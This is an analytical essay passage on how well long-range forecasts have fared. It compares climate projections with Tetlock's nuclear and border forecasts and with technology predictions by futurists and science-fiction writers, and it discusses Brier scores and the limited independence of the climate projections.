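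*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts after the last ones came due in 2022. It used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table also gives two benchmarks. One assumes that nothing will change, and the other assigns every country a probability equal to the observed frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

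| Forecast | No change | Actual frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

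At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was less than half the error from forecasting no change. On average, they gave a 72% probability to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about 2.5 times as fast as they did in the nuclear forecasts.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in the underlying science. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has an equally good theory of when borders move. They also think answering four questions could reproduce much of the nuclear specialists' judgement: whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it feels threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or incentives could stop it. Early climate forecasters similarly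 got useful answers from a few variables in a simple energy balance model.

The sample is small, however. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the study counts five changes because forecasters answered questions about two of these countries in both years. Forecasters could give probabilities only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving questions to give long-range forecasting a "sporting chance".

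Their data on nuclear war show how much a good score can depend on an event not happening during the forecast period. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a single attack in that time, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts combined.

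### Forecasts of technology

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a work of professional futurism that listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes a later assessment by Richard Albright, who asked eight experts to rate each forecast. The experts judged about 45% of them accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation.

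Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser reads this as their probability that each innovation would arrive, because they gave odds as high as five to one, or 83%, to a separate list of "less likely" innovations. On that reading, they were badly overconfident. If they had given every item a 92.5% probability and 45% had come true, their Brier score would be about 0.47, almost twice the error from answering 50% each time.

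Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). To judge how seriously to take forecasts about advanced AI, he commissioned the research group Arb to collect predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction rather than their forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The table leaves out 69 predictions that Arb found ambiguous or nearly right.

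| Writer | Correct, all predictions | Correct, predictions rated difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Together the three writers got 44% right, almost the same as Kahn and Wiener. Karnofsky thinks this is respectable for bold predictions made with little effort, and that being overconfident is different from being unable to foresee anything.

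Separating the two is reasonable, but the figures can't show that 44% is good, because nobody knows how many of these predictions an ordinary reader of the time would have got right. The difficulty ratings don't answer that question either. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the "difficult" predictions than on the rest, which suggests that the ratings measured difficulty poorly. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb filled in an average one.

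Other evaluations of futurists give very different results. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 and 2019. About as many of the 2009 predictions came true as failed, but failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one for 2019. According to the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the writer Dan Luu disputes Karnofsky's verdict and considers futurists' record quite bad overall.

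These hit rates are hard to compare with the climate scores. Ten of the 17 climate projections were consistent with the temperatures that followed, a hit rate of 59%, but that figure depends on how wide a margin the scorer allows. A scorer can also measure how far a warming projection missed, for example by being 24% too high, while a prediction of human hibernation is either right or wrong.

### What made warming forecastable

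Global warming is easier to forecast than most things people care about, for several reasons. The basic physics doesn't change. Carbon dioxide absorbs thermal radiation just as it did when Manabe and Wetherald built their model in 1967, so a calculation from that year still applies. The effect of clouds was much less certain, and still is, but forecasters knew enough to get the direction and rough size of the change right.

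Carbon dioxide, the cause of the warming, also accumulates slowly. Much of what people emit stays in the air for a long time, so the concentration in 30 years depends on total emissions over the period and very little on emissions in any one year. A recession that cut global emissions by 10% for a year would lower the concentration by about half a part per million, out of more than 400.

The ocean's slow response further steadied the temperature that the 1970s models were used to forecast, but those models left the ocean out and so were too responsive.

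Averaging over the whole planet and several decades removes much of the remaining noise, which is far larger in a single city's weather.

It also helped that carbon dioxide was the main driver, though it was less dominant than it looks. It accounts for about three-quarters of today's net human forcing but only a little over half of the warming influences, because aerosols offset much of the effect of the other gases. A common scale was more useful than a single driver. Physicists can express the effects of a gas, a volcano or a change in the Sun in watts per square metre and add them up, so a forecaster who has left something out can find and correct the omission.

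Disturbances to the climate also tend to fade, as the cooling after the Pinatubo eruption did, whereas a war or revolution can have lasting effects on politics. Sceptics about long-range forecasting, as Tetlock and colleagues describe them, expect small events to change the course of history, with no way of knowing whether it will return to its earlier path. Optimists reply that some social systems correct themselves, at least for a time.

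### Which half of the climate forecast do other forecasts resemble?

Physics governs one part of a climate projection, how temperature responds to forcing. The forcing itself depends largely on technology, population, the economy and people's choices, and Hausfather and colleagues think climate modellers cannot be expected to predict these accurately.

In the best-known overestimates, from 1988 and 1990, errors in forcing were larger than errors in the response. People's choices explain only part of the forcing error, because some of it was scientific.

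Estimates of the response also seem to have improved with time, since average skill on implied TCR rose from the 1970s to the 1980s and again after 1990. Forecasts of forcing show no such improvement, since some of the largest errors were in forecasts made in 1988 and 1990. Each period includes only a few forecasts, but the pattern makes sense. Better measurements of the ocean or clouds remain useful in every later forecast, while energy use in the 1980s is a weak guide to energy use in the 2030s.

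Most forecasts in economics, technology and politics resemble the forecast of emissions because they concern people, who can learn, bargain and change their minds in response to a forecast. The CFC phase-out that made the 1988 scenarios outdated was itself partly a response to scientists' warnings. Tetlock's earlier research suggests that such forecasts are difficult even over short periods. Experts had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past frequencies when they forecast economic indicators, policy changes and how long leaders would stay in office.

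Population is an exception because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years are alive today, birth rates usually change gradually, and a global total averages out local events. A 1980 forecast, one of Muehlhauser's examples, put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast overstated the growth from 1975 by a little over a tenth. By comparison, a 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000 overstated the rise by about a quarter.

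Technology falls somewhere in between. A long-running trend, such as the falling cost of a mass-produced product, has some of the same steadiness, although no physical law keeps it going. Whether and when someone will invent a particular device depends more on single events. Kahn and Wiener wrote in 1967 that broad long-term trends are "far more recognizable and projectable" than sequences of unique events, but their list of 100 innovations consisted largely of such events.

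Politics contains both kinds of question. The nuclear forecasts were more like the physical half of a climate projection than the border forecasts were, because a weapons programme takes years and leaves visible signs, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Even so, a handful of people decide whether to test a bomb, and no law of physics determines their choice.

### Why 17 projections are not 17 successes

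The 17 climate projections provide more evidence about long-range forecasting than a single test would, but less than 17 independent tests, because they are only partly independent of one another.

The forecasts in this record share authors and much of their physics. Several forecasters in the 1970s borrowed the same climate sensitivity, and their projections would have failed together if it had been badly wrong. The IPCC's first three reports used simple models tuned to match larger ones, so an error in the larger models could have carried over into the simple ones.

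The 17 comparisons also share most of their years. Sixteen include 1995–2000, and eleven end in 2017. The whole period, from 1970 to 2017, is too short for two separate 30-year tests.

A standard formula shows how much such overlap costs. If the errors of any two projections have a correlation of r, the average of n projections is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

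If 17 projections have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, they are equivalent to about four independent tests. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about two. The true correlation is hard to estimate, but it is unlikely to be near zero when the projections cover the same planet and period and use the same set of equations.

Newer climate models have the same problem on a larger scale. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) started with 216 simulations from 37 CMIP5 models, then removed closely related models. It dropped two Norwegian models because they were similar to an American one, and left out others that had borrowed components or used outdated versions of them. According to *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009), such shared methods and defects mean that the spread between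 models probably understates the real uncertainty.

Testing an old result on a new generation of models is only a partly independent check, because research centres reuse code from earlier generations. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) makes this point but notes that many of the cloud formulas in CMIP6 were new, which makes those models more independent of CMIP5 than they might otherwise have been.

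Forecasts of things other than the global average provide more independent evidence. Manabe's projections for the stratosphere, the Arctic and the contrast between land and sea could each have been wrong even if the global trend was right, so together they provide more evidence than three more projections of the global trend would.

### Does the record support long-range forecasts elsewhere?

The climate record gives some support to the view that long-range forecasting can work. A 2019 article on RealClimate concluded that the old projections' success should increase confidence that current climate models work "for mostly the right reasons". The 1970s forecasters projected warming when the recent trend seemed to point towards cooling, so a forecaster who understands what drives a change can predict a reversal that extrapolation would miss. The nuclear specialists' results fit this view, because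 they too did best on a subject with firm engineering behind it.

The opposing view is that little of this record applies to other fields because climate is unusually easy to forecast. Critics made the same objection to Tetlock's questions, which he had chosen because the answers change slowly. Global temperature is a similarly favorable example, and someone who wanted to discredit long-range forecasting could pick human hibernation instead. Neither example shows how well the average long-range forecast does, and it is not clear what a representative sample would contain.

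The climate record also shows that a forecast can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish between forecasters who are right for sound reasons, right because their errors cancelled, wrong despite sound reasoning, and wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning. Mitchell's 1970 projection was right because its errors cancelled. The IPCC's 1990 projection was wrong mainly because of its forcing, although its temperature response was fairly sound. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection was wrong in both respects.

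Researchers can check whether a climate projection was right by luck because they can replace the forcing it assumed with estimates of the actual forcing. A list of futurists' hits and misses contains only outcomes, so it can't show which hits were luck. Forecasters in other fields could make this check possible even where they can't match the accuracy of climate science. An economist, for example, could publish the growth expected at several interest rates, so that someone could later compare actual growth with the forecast for the rate that applied.

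According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), historical climate data have not identified a single best model, so some researchers advise policymakers to treat several credible models as possibly correct. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) points out that real tests of climate projections have come decades after publication, long after scientists had replaced the models. A field with weaker theories and fewer measurements than climate science would learn even more slowly.

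Climate forecasters in the 1970s left out both the ocean, which slows warming, and some of the gases that add to it. The claim that early models ran hot because they neglected the deep ocean covers only the first error. It suggests that people should discount long-range forecasts of change because forecasters overlook whatever slows it. Some of the technology record seems to support this rule. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 had not come true by then. But a list of predicted inventions includes those that didn't arrive and omits those that nobody predicted, so it exaggerates how much forecasters overestimate change.

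People can also underestimate how risk builds up over time. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance of an event in five years implies a 19% chance in ten years and a 41% chance in 25. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who began with 10% or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk implies.

Over 25 years, forecasts of nuclear declarations were on average about six percentage points too high, while forecasts of border changes were about three points too low. Cutting every forecast of change by the same proportion would have improved the average nuclear forecast but made the average border forecast worse.
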